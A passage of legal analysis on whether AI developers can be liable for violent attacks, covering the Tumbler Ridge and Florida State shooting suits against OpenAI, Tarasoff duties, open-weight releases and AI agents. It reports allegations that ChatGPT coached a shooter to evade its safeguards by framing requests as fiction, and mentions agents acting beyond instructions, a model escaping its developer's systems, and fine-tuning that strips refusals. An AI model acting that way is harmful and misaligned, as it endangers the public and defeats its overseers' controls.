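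An AI developer can't easily combine Section 230 immunity with a First Amendment defense. If OpenAI calls ChatGPT's answers its own expression, it strengthens its First Amendment defense but comes close to admitting that it is responsible for creating them, which would defeat the immunity. American procedure lets a defendant plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge who accepts one of these will find it hard to accept the other for the same answer. The developer could reduce the conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, which doesn't require it to claim authorship.

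A developer wouldn't gain Section 230 immunity by disclaiming authorship of its model's output. The statute applies to "information", whether or not it is anyone's speech, and doesn't protect anyone even partly responsible for creating it. A developer that persuaded a court that the output expresses nobody's ideas would lose its First Amendment defense and could still be denied immunity as the only company that created the text.

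## Negligence, product defect and the duty to warn

If Section 230 doesn't protect text that a model composes, victims can sue its developer under ordinary tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness and selling defective products. The victims of the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University rely mostly on this law. A plaintiff under the Anti-Terrorism Act has to prove that the company knowingly helped, and a prosecutor alleging complicity usually has to prove that it wanted the crime to happen. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff only has to prove carelessness, and it doesn't matter whether the attacker had ties to a designated organization.

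### What plaintiffs have to prove

Suppose a hotel leaves the lock on a guest's door broken for a week, and an intruder comes in and attacks her. To win a negligence suit, she must show that the hotel had a *duty* to take care for her safety, that it *breached* the duty by doing less than a reasonable hotel would have, and that the breach *caused* her injury. Hotels owe their guests this duty, and a reasonable hotel would have fixed the lock. But if the intruder had a master key, she would lose on causation, because a working lock wouldn't have stopped him.

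Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. A product has a *design defect* if it is unreasonably dangerous even when made exactly as planned. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can instead show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A maker can also be liable for *failure to warn* users about dangers they wouldn't recognize. The *duty to warn* is a separate obligation to alert a potential victim or the police to someone else's plans.

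OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction gives plaintiffs a reason to sue over missing features, such as a reliable way to stop banned users from returning. A claim that the model's answers were too useful looks more like a claim about ideas.

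### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then shot herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Nobody disputes that staff discussed calling the police and that the company didn't call them. According to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing some of the families, the families allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". They also allege that a specialized safety team concluded that she posed a credible and specific threat to real people and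 urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the leaders overruled the team. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and allegedly continued the same conversations.

*British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the province's complaint names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who overruled the staff. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Altman later told the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police, which is not an admission that the law required it to. His role affects how much money is at stake because California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the wrong.

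Edelson PC filed the first seven suits in federal court in San Francisco on April 29, 2026. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. They also bring claims for wrongful death and unfair competition. They want damages and a court order that, according to KRDO, would make OpenAI keep banned users from opening new accounts, notify police when its systems flag a risk of real-world harm, and submit to independent monitoring. Thirty people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. They accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

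Aiding and abetting is the hardest of these claims to prove. In a California civil case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help or encouragement. A reviewer who feared, eight months before a shooting, that the user might shoot someone didn't necessarily know of any specific wrong. The company could still be negligent if it did nothing about that fear.

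British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, seeking the costs of a replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the attack. The province also complained that OpenAI wouldn't give it the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary by Lee, a Canadian lawyer, describes the province's legal theory as new and the obstacles as real. One obstacle is that American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from whoever made those services necessary. The federal appeals court in San Francisco applied that rule in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), when a city tried to charge a railroad for evacuating residents after a derailment.

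OpenAI first responded that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). It invoked *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. The victims, the school and the police are in Canada, but the people who decided not to call the police worked for a San Francisco company. GX94 Radio reports that the plaintiffs chose California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering. That reason won't help them much, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less favorable foreign law should ordinarily carry little weight.

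### 1,800 refusals

In December OpenAI moved to dismiss on a second ground, that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs blame updates in the fall of 2025 for making violent content easier to get. OpenAI replied that Van Rootselaar disliked the updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

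These figures are weaker evidence for OpenAI than they seem, because a count of refusals doesn't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. Two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, summarized in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), report that the chatbot advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested improvements. The 1,800 refusals also mean that the company's software repeatedly recognized her as a problem. The plaintiffs can therefore use the same refusals that OpenAI can cite as evidence of care to argue that the company had every reason to look more closely.

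The conversations are due to become easier to check. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them entirely sealed. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts what service providers may disclose about users' messages. Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

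Corley allowed redactions of specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to living third parties. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on December 8, but whether to seal the complete chat logs remained open to further argument. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because, she wrote, ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are a "central issue" in the cases. Her order concerns only public access, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the shooting suits.

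### The Florida State University suits

In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Vandana Joshi is suing eleven OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting, on behalf of the estate of her husband, Tiru Chabba. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) reports her allegation that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months before the attack. PBS reports that authorities have said ChatGPT also told him an attack gets more media attention if children are involved. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August. Two more complaints in the same court, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, also name Sam Altman and appear to concern the same shooting.

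OpenAI has moved to dismiss Joshi's suit, denying that it could have known Ikner's plans or had a duty to warn, Law360 reports. Foreseeability matters at two stages of a Florida negligence case. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a company owes a duty if its conduct creates a foreseeable, general risk of the kind of harm that occurred. At the causation stage, a jury usually decides whether the company could foresee roughly what happened to this particular victim.

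Joshi's public argument has focused on the first stage. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), she said "It's happened before" and that it was only a matter of time before it happened again. If a judge accepts that chatbot-assisted violence was a known general risk, OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan won't defeat the claim that it owed a duty.

OpenAI can cite *James v. Meow Media* (2002). The parents of three students whom Michael Carneal killed at a Kentucky high school sued the makers of violent games, films and websites he had used. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the companies couldn't have foreseen that Carneal would respond to their work by killing people, and it refused to treat the ideas and images in that work as products. Unlike the game companies, which had heard nothing from Carneal, OpenAI had processed Ikner's questions on its servers before the shooting.

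The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can say that staff read the warning signs and kept quiet. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's conversations in time, so the Florida plaintiffs rely more on what ChatGPT told him and on the safeguards it lacked. That reliance exposes them more to a First Amendment defense.

### Suits by state governments

Florida and Oregon are also suing OpenAI, mainly to protect consumers. Florida's suit accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the Florida State University shooter, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. It also alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users of its dangers. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state wants damages and an end to deceptive and dangerous practices. The state has also asked for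 a halt to new models, far more than the families in either case would need to prevent a similar attack.

Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court on November 17, 2026. The state also wants stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) focuses on suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence, and mentions violence against others only briefly.

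If OpenAI misled customers about safety, a state can usually win under consumer protection law without having to prove, as a widow would, that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But that win would do little to settle whether a developer owes a legal duty to a stranger whom one of its users shoots.

### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The main exception is a special relationship, like the one between the hotel and its guest. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court extended the exception to psychotherapists. The argument over OpenAI's silence is largely about how far that case reaches.

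Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

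The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court also held that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. OpenAI now says that it lacks the "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". Whether that is right depends on how many of the facts behind *Tarasoff* have an equivalent in OpenAI's business.

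**Special relationship.** OpenAI has the better argument that it lacks the kind of special relationship with its users that a therapist has with a patient. A therapist chooses to treat a patient, meets him repeatedly and can try to have him committed, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of customers and can only close their accounts. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. It reasoned that no website could function if passing on users' messages created a duty of care. On the other side, a chatbot does more than pass on messages, and some users confide in it as they would in a therapist. California has also recognized new special relationships since *Tarasoff*, for example between universities and their students in 2018.

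**Identifiable victim.** In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighborhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat was to a large group rather than a specific person. Nothing public shows that Van Rootselaar named her victims in June 2025, though the families allege a specific threat to real people. An identifiable victim would be easier to show in the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in August 2025 and whose estate Edelson PC also represents. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was a threat to him, so anyone who read the chats would have seen that she in particular was in danger.

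The requirement of an identifiable victim makes less sense when the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to call the police. Warning a victim requires knowing who she is, but the police can visit the person making the threats. They mainly need to know who he is, and OpenAI may have that information.

Therapists are trained to assess patients and can ask them follow-up questions, yet they often predict violence badly. OpenAI's reviewers read text from someone they have never met. With so many users, mistakes are also inevitable. Suppose ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a system flags nine of them along with one in every 100,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless people, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The difficulty of prediction is a good argument against a duty to report every flag. It is a much weaker argument if, as the families allege, a trained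 team read the conversations and concluded that the threat was credible. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with only part of *Tarasoff*, would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predicted violence, and the families allege that OpenAI's team did predict it.

The dissent in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them. The majority replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". OpenAI has less confidentiality to protect, because no professional privilege covers chats with ChatGPT and the company already reserves the right to refer users to the police. Even if the Stored Communications Act applied, it would let a provider tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI was therefore probably free to call the police, but that doesn't establish that it had a duty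 to.

The comparison is closest on confidentiality and the judgment that the safety team allegedly made, and weakest on the relationship, which is the basis of the duty. It would also be harder to use in Florida, where an appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it doubted that psychiatrists can predict violence. The legislature has since required mental health professionals to report specific threats to the police, but that requirement doesn't cover a software company.

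Plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by choosing to screen conversations for threats. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if people rely on the protection. But the screening didn't make Van Rootselaar more dangerous, and it is hard to see how a family in Tumbler Ridge relied on a review process it had probably never heard of. This partly answers the worry that companies face more liability if they monitor than if they don't. Monitoring produces evidence of what a company knew, but it doesn't necessarily create a duty to act on it.

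A claim about ChatGPT's answers doesn't need a special relationship, because the company would be responsible for a danger it helped create. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, even though the teenagers were driving and the station had only broadcast the contest. The plaintiffs therefore have to decide which claim to emphasize. The claim about silence avoids most of the First Amendment problem but needs a duty that no court has yet imposed on a chatbot company, while the claim about answers relies on a more ordinary duty but raises the First Amendment problem.

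### The attacker's own crime

A careless company is liable only if its carelessness caused the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. But the chain holds if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a lock broken, for example, can't avoid liability by blaming an intruder, because locks are meant to keep intruders out. Developers train models to refuse help with violence because some users are violent, so plaintiffs will say that a shooting is the kind of harm the safeguards were meant to prevent. The New York judges who dismissed the Buffalo claims against social media companies took a narrower view of what was foreseeable, but those companies had not given the gunman tailored answers.

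The other part of causation is whether the attack would have happened anyway. OpenAI's point that ChatGPT repeated public information is stronger here than as a defense to a charge of complicity, where it is weak. If Ikner could have found the student union's busiest hour on another website in a minute, a refusal might have changed nothing.

The availability of the information elsewhere doesn't settle the question, because an attacker still has to find it, understand it, trust it and stay determined. A model that corrects a mistake in his plan may save him weeks, or supply something he wouldn't have worked out. Months of tailored advice are also harder to replace than a single fact. Van Rootselaar's reported remark about switching to another AI model gives some support to OpenAI's case that refusals only send people elsewhere, but nobody has publicly shown that she got the same help there.

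For the failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs must show that a report to the police would more likely than not have prevented the attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Officers might have found grounds to intervene, or they might have talked to her and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. The plaintiffs will need evidence from Canadian police about how they handle such reports.

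### What survives in the four cases

The *unknown user* case is more viable in tort than under terrorism or complicity law, because the plaintiff needn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the attacker. She can argue that a reasonable developer would have built a model that recognized a stated plan and refused to help. The claim probably fails if the model gave only a few harmless-looking facts, but it has a real chance if the user described his target, the model coached him, and a practical safeguard would have prevented the coaching.

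The *flagged user* case has the strongest evidence of carelessness, but the duty is most doubtful. A company that restores a banned user's account is in a weaker position than one that keeps the ban. In a stalking suit that Edelson PC filed in April 2026, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged her former partner for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer later restored his account. Because restoring an account is an act rather than an omission, a victim of a later attack could argue that the company itself renewed the danger and that she didn't need a special relationship to establish a duty.

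If the group in the *known organization* case used the model only to translate letters, victims face much the same obstacle in tort as under the Anti-Terrorism Act, because the translations probably didn't cause the attack. A violation of section 2339B might help prove carelessness, but it wouldn't prove causation.

The developer of a *purpose-built model* would struggle to defend a design that mainly benefits people planning murder. If a buyer uses the model's attack plan, the resulting crime is what the developer intended, so it is unlikely to be a superseding cause. Tort law matters most here when the killer is an American acting alone, because his victims have no claim under the Anti-Terrorism Act. The developer might still have no money to pay them.

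## Downloadable models and agents that act

The suits against OpenAI depend on the company's continuing relationship with its users, whose conversations it stored and whose accounts it could close. The developer of an open-weight model has no such relationship with the people who run it. AI agents raise a different difficulty because they are models that take steps for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. Their developers may have to answer for those acts as well as for the text the models produce.

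### Release without users

Developers of open-weight models upload the models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, usually from a public repository. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle such models, points out that nobody can recall released weights and that developers share no standards for deciding when to release them. Users can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the repository Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without safeguards.

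Open release weakens most claims against a developer, starting with the claim that it provided material support. Model weights could count as support under section 2339B, because the definition includes intangible property, but the developer offers them to everyone. If a Hezbollah engineer downloads the file, the developer is like a publisher whose textbook he bought in a shop. The developer's legal position would be much worse if its staff knew who he was and helped him install the model.

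Knowledge is harder still to prove, because the developer doesn't see users' conversations or receive flags about them. It may learn from the press that Boko Haram is using its model, but a guilty state of mind has to accompany the act, and the model has already been released. The news would matter more when the developer released its next version. A prosecutor might call open release a form of willful blindness, but would have to show that the developer believed a particular crime or customer was highly probable and released the model openly to avoid finding out.

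The developer also gives no continuing help unless it supplies updates or technical support, and it can't warn the police about conversations it never sees. Product law sometimes requires a seller to warn buyers about dangers it discovers after the sale. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, that duty applies only if the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning. A developer often can't identify the people who downloaded its model, and a warning is useless if the person who receives it is the attacker.

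The *flagged user* and *known organization* cases therefore mostly don't arise, but the *unknown user* and *purpose-built model* cases remain. A developer that published a model tuned for bombings could still violate section 842(p), the law on bomb-making instructions, because the intent-based offense in that section doesn't require a known recipient. A court would first have to accept that model weights are "information" about making explosives.

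Section 230 offers the developer of a downloadable model little protection, because it covers services that give users access to a server, and a downloaded model can run without one. A repository that hosts the model has a better claim to immunity for weights that other people upload. In a sanctions case, the developer has a better argument than the operator of a hosted model, because published weights are complete before anyone asks for them and so look more like exempt informational material than a chatbot's answers do.

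### Books, source code and fertilizer

Released weights, like a published book, can't be recalled, and developers would like courts to treat releasing them as publishing. The comparison is imperfect because people can read a book, while weights are billions of numbers useful mainly for running a model. Computer code is a closer comparison, and judges have disagreed about how to treat it since the 1990s.

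In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged a rule that required a government license before he could publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him, holding that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive as cryptographers used it. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. But protected code can still be regulated, and the court sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the government's interests justified the restriction.

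The Third Circuit has since taken a narrower view. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital files for 3D-printing guns, and a company that publishes such files sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, because nobody uses a score without expressing something, whereas code can make a machine act. Courts must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files expressed. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split between the circuits. The Court told New Jersey to respond in September, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey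 AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

Under Krause's approach, a scientist who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how the model works has a plausible claim to First Amendment coverage, while a company that publishes them so that customers can run the model has a weaker one. *Junger* helps both less than it may seem to, because weights are even harder for people to read than compiled code, whose First Amendment status *Bernstein* left undecided.

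If weights aren't speech, courts may treat them like any other lawful product that criminals misuse. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. The federal appeals court in Denver rejected their claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect. By that standard, an open-weight model that works well for its ordinary users isn't defective just because a bomber can also use it.

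### Whether release can be negligent

Together, these rules seem to reward developers for giving up control, since a company that publishes its model has no user records that could become evidence against it. Federal prosecutors have also reassured developers. In his August 2025 speech defending neutral tools, Matthew Galeotti said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", according to Just Security. He added that a developer who contributes to an open-source project without intending to aid a crime isn't criminally liable.

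The reply is that releasing a model is a decision, and a developer can make it carelessly. *Responsibility follows control* assigns responsibility to whoever made each choice: model developers for training and release, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the supposed immunity of open-source developers rests on a discredited rule that once protected charities from lawsuits. A hospital must take care even with patients it treats for free, and by the same reasoning a company must take care with a model it gives away.

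Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion and explains why plaintiffs would need negligence law in particular. Product liability applies to commercial sellers and distributors. It might cover a company that gives away a model to promote its other products, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a release without a commercial motive. The ordinary duty of care has no such limit, although a judge could create an exception for policy reasons.

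Ramakrishnan also cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which plaintiffs could use to answer the fertilizer case. The widow of a Florida man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse. If a developer can be negligent for failing to protect a dangerous model from theft, it would be odd if releasing that model publicly could never be negligent.

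Whether a model is more like fertilizer or anthrax depends on what it can do and how easily an attacker could do the same without it. Most models released so far are probably closer to fertilizer. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be closer to anthrax, and a court might find the developer negligent for releasing it, even if the developer had trained it to refuse such requests.

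A plaintiff would also have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The developer could have tested the model after deliberately removing its refusals, as OpenAI did before releasing open weights in August 2025, or offered hosted access first and watched for misuse. Precautions can also hinder harmless users. Ramakrishnan notes that tuning an open model so that nobody can use it to cause a pandemic would also limit legitimate biological research. Releasing weights has safety benefits too, because outside researchers can then run experiments that a company's own interface doesn't allow.

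The reply seems right about negligence, but it doesn't establish the knowledge or intent that terrorism and complicity law require. Open release therefore removes much of a developer's criminal exposure but leaves a civil claim that is hard to win. Without logs, the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used unless police recover his computer.

### When someone else removes the refusals

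Suppose a company releases a model that refuses to discuss explosives. A stranger fine-tunes it to answer everything and posts the new version, which an attacker then uses. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks of such modification. Here, the company built the model's ability to help, the stranger removed its refusals, and neither knew the attacker.

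The company would argue that the stranger's act broke the chain of causation. That argument is convincing when the modification is unusual. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model for medical diagnosis. He thinks no court would hold the original developer liable for a patient's injury unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. But people routinely remove refusals from models, and a developer can hardly call this unforeseeable when thousands of such versions are online. Even so, foreseeability alone may not be enough. Ramakrishnan finds it much less clear that victims of defamation should be able to sue the original developer when someone else has removed the model's safeguards against it, because such suits might make open development too expensive.

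The person who removed the refusals is a more natural defendant, but he isn't necessarily an accomplice. People want unrestricted models for fiction, security research and many other lawful purposes, so such a model isn't tailored to crime in the sense *Cox* requires. His model would come much closer to the *purpose-built model* if he trained it on bomb-making manuals and advertised it to extremists. He may also be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, which gives victims a reason to sue the original company.

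### When the output is an act

Speech defenses are weaker when a model acts. A chatbot that explains how to order a chemical produces words for a reader, while an agent that orders it sends a command to a shop's computer. The Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that a programmer's communication to a computer is never protected speech. Users' right to receive information doesn't help much either, because the user receives a chemical rather than information.

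In *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld an ordinance that barred websites from processing bookings for unregistered vacation rentals. It held that the ordinance regulated transactions, so neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the sites. A court would probably treat a booking made by an AI agent the same way. But some of an agent's acts, such as posting an essay at the user's request, would still be speech.

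An agent's purchase is also clearer evidence of help than a model's answer, though prosecutors would still have to prove a guilty state of mind.

### The user's instrument

A person can't escape liability for a crime by getting someone else to carry it out unknowingly. Lawyers call that other person an innocent agent. In an English case, *R v. Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a small child later gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although events hadn't followed her plan. Section 2(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies a similar rule to anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself.

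If a user tells an AI agent to buy bomb components, he is guilty of the same crime as if he had bought them himself. A court doesn't have to decide whether software can be an "innocent agent", because someone who uses a tool is responsible for what he does with it. The doctrine assigns guilt to the person with the criminal purpose, so it wouldn't make the developer guilty unless the developer shared that purpose.

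The law is harder to apply when an agent commits a wrong nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs without being told to, and a model that escaped from its developer's internal systems and hacked into another company. If neither the user nor the developer intended the act, there may be no one guilty of a crime that requires intent, and a prosecutor would need evidence of recklessness.

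Civil law could treat the agent as an employee, making whoever it works for liable for its wrongs. Courts would then have to decide whether it works for the user or the developer. Employers also generally aren't liable for acts unrelated to the job. In Ramakrishnan's example, an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, and the fraud probably falls outside its job. The approach also fails for open weights, because a model running on someone else's computer isn't working for the company that released it.

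Ramakrishnan also warns that basing liability on whether the model behaved reasonably could lead a developer to train it to refuse suspicious requests instead of checking customers' identities, even where identity checks would prevent more harm. He would keep liability based on the developer's own care, but let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that closely resembles a crime.

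Legislators have mostly tried to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their AI systems. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. "Modified" would include people who fine-tune open models. The law creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs, but it doesn't appear to have become law. Florida's proposed crime for companies whose AI systems participate in crimes would apply more easily to an agent's purchase than to a chatbot's answer.

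### One purchase, three ways

Suppose a man planning a bombing wants a chemical that sellers may supply only to permit holders, and he has no permit. He asks a hosted chatbot how to get it, and the chatbot explains how to deceive a seller. The developer has a record of the conversation, which victims can use to argue that a careful company would have recognized the plan and refused to help. The developer can raise a First Amendment defense, and a criminal charge would probably fail unless an employee had read the conversation in time.

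An attacker can get the same explanation from a downloaded model as from a hosted one, but the developer has no chance to see the request or stop the answer. Victims would have to argue that the developer should not have released the model, or should have made it safer first. If someone else had changed the model so that it no longer refused such requests, victims would also have to show that the developer should have expected that change.

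If a hosted agent makes the purchase, the developer's systems have filled in the false permit details and placed the order. The developer cannot say that it only supplied information, and it could have stopped the transaction at payment. A victim could argue that the developer should have taken an ordinary precaution, such as requiring the agent to stop before buying restricted goods. This is therefore the strongest of the three negligence claims, although the buyer is still the only person who clearly intended a crime.

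He could also run the agent on a downloaded model. No developer would then be monitoring the purchase, and the seller and the payment company might be the only businesses able to stop it.

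## British and European terrorism offences

American prosecutors would struggle to convict a chatbot's developer, mainly because they would have to prove that someone at the company knew of a crime or wanted it to happen. Some British terrorism offences require only recklessness, which could put developers at greater risk in Britain than in the United States. But those offences also require a particular act, such as publishing a statement to the public, and it is doubtful that a company does this when its model answers one user.

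### Encouraging, disseminating and collecting

British law defines terrorism, roughly, as serious violence or disruption meant to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2019 until November 2026, notes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) that the authorities did not classify the 2024 attack on a children's dance class in Southport as terrorism. A school shooting by someone with no such cause would likewise fall under the ordinary law of murder.

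Three offences matter most for a chatbot's answers, the first two in the Terrorism Act 2006 and the third in the Terrorism Act 2000. Each carries up to 15 years in prison.

| | Encouragement (section 1) | Dissemination (section 2) | Collecting information (section 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Publishing a statement, or causing someone else to | Distributing, selling or transmitting a terrorist publication, or providing a service through which others can obtain or read it | Collecting, recording or possessing information, or viewing it online |
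| Material | A reasonable person would probably take it as encouraging terrorism | It encourages terrorism, or its audience would see it as meant mainly to be useful to terrorists | It is likely to be useful to a terrorist |
| Audience | Members of the public | Anyone, even one person | None needed |
| Mental state | Intent or recklessness | Intent or recklessness | Knowing what kind of information it is |

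Recklessness means much the same as in American law. Under section 1, a man who posts a picture of the Christchurch mosque attacker and calls him a hero can be guilty if he realized the post might encourage someone to copy the attack, even if nobody did. Hall's *Explanation of offence* (2026) uses that picture as an example of glorification, which counts as indirect encouragement if people could infer that they should copy the attacker. In the United States, *Brandenburg* would protect the post.

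A publisher who acted recklessly has a defense if it was clear that the statement did not express his views or have his endorsement. A developer could cite its usage rules and the warnings around its chatbot, but Hall knows of no reported case in which the defense has arisen.

Section 58 has no close American equivalent, because it applies even to people who have no plan to attack anyone. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited it to information that by its nature is designed to give practical help, such as a bomb recipe but not a train timetable. People with a reasonable excuse, such as journalists and academics, are not guilty. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, mentions a white supremacist convicted of having a copy of the *Anarchist Cookbook*. He thinks the section would also cover a chatbot's advice on driving a vehicle into people on a bridge. The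 person who keeps that advice commits the offense, not the company whose model wrote it.

### Who publishes a private answer

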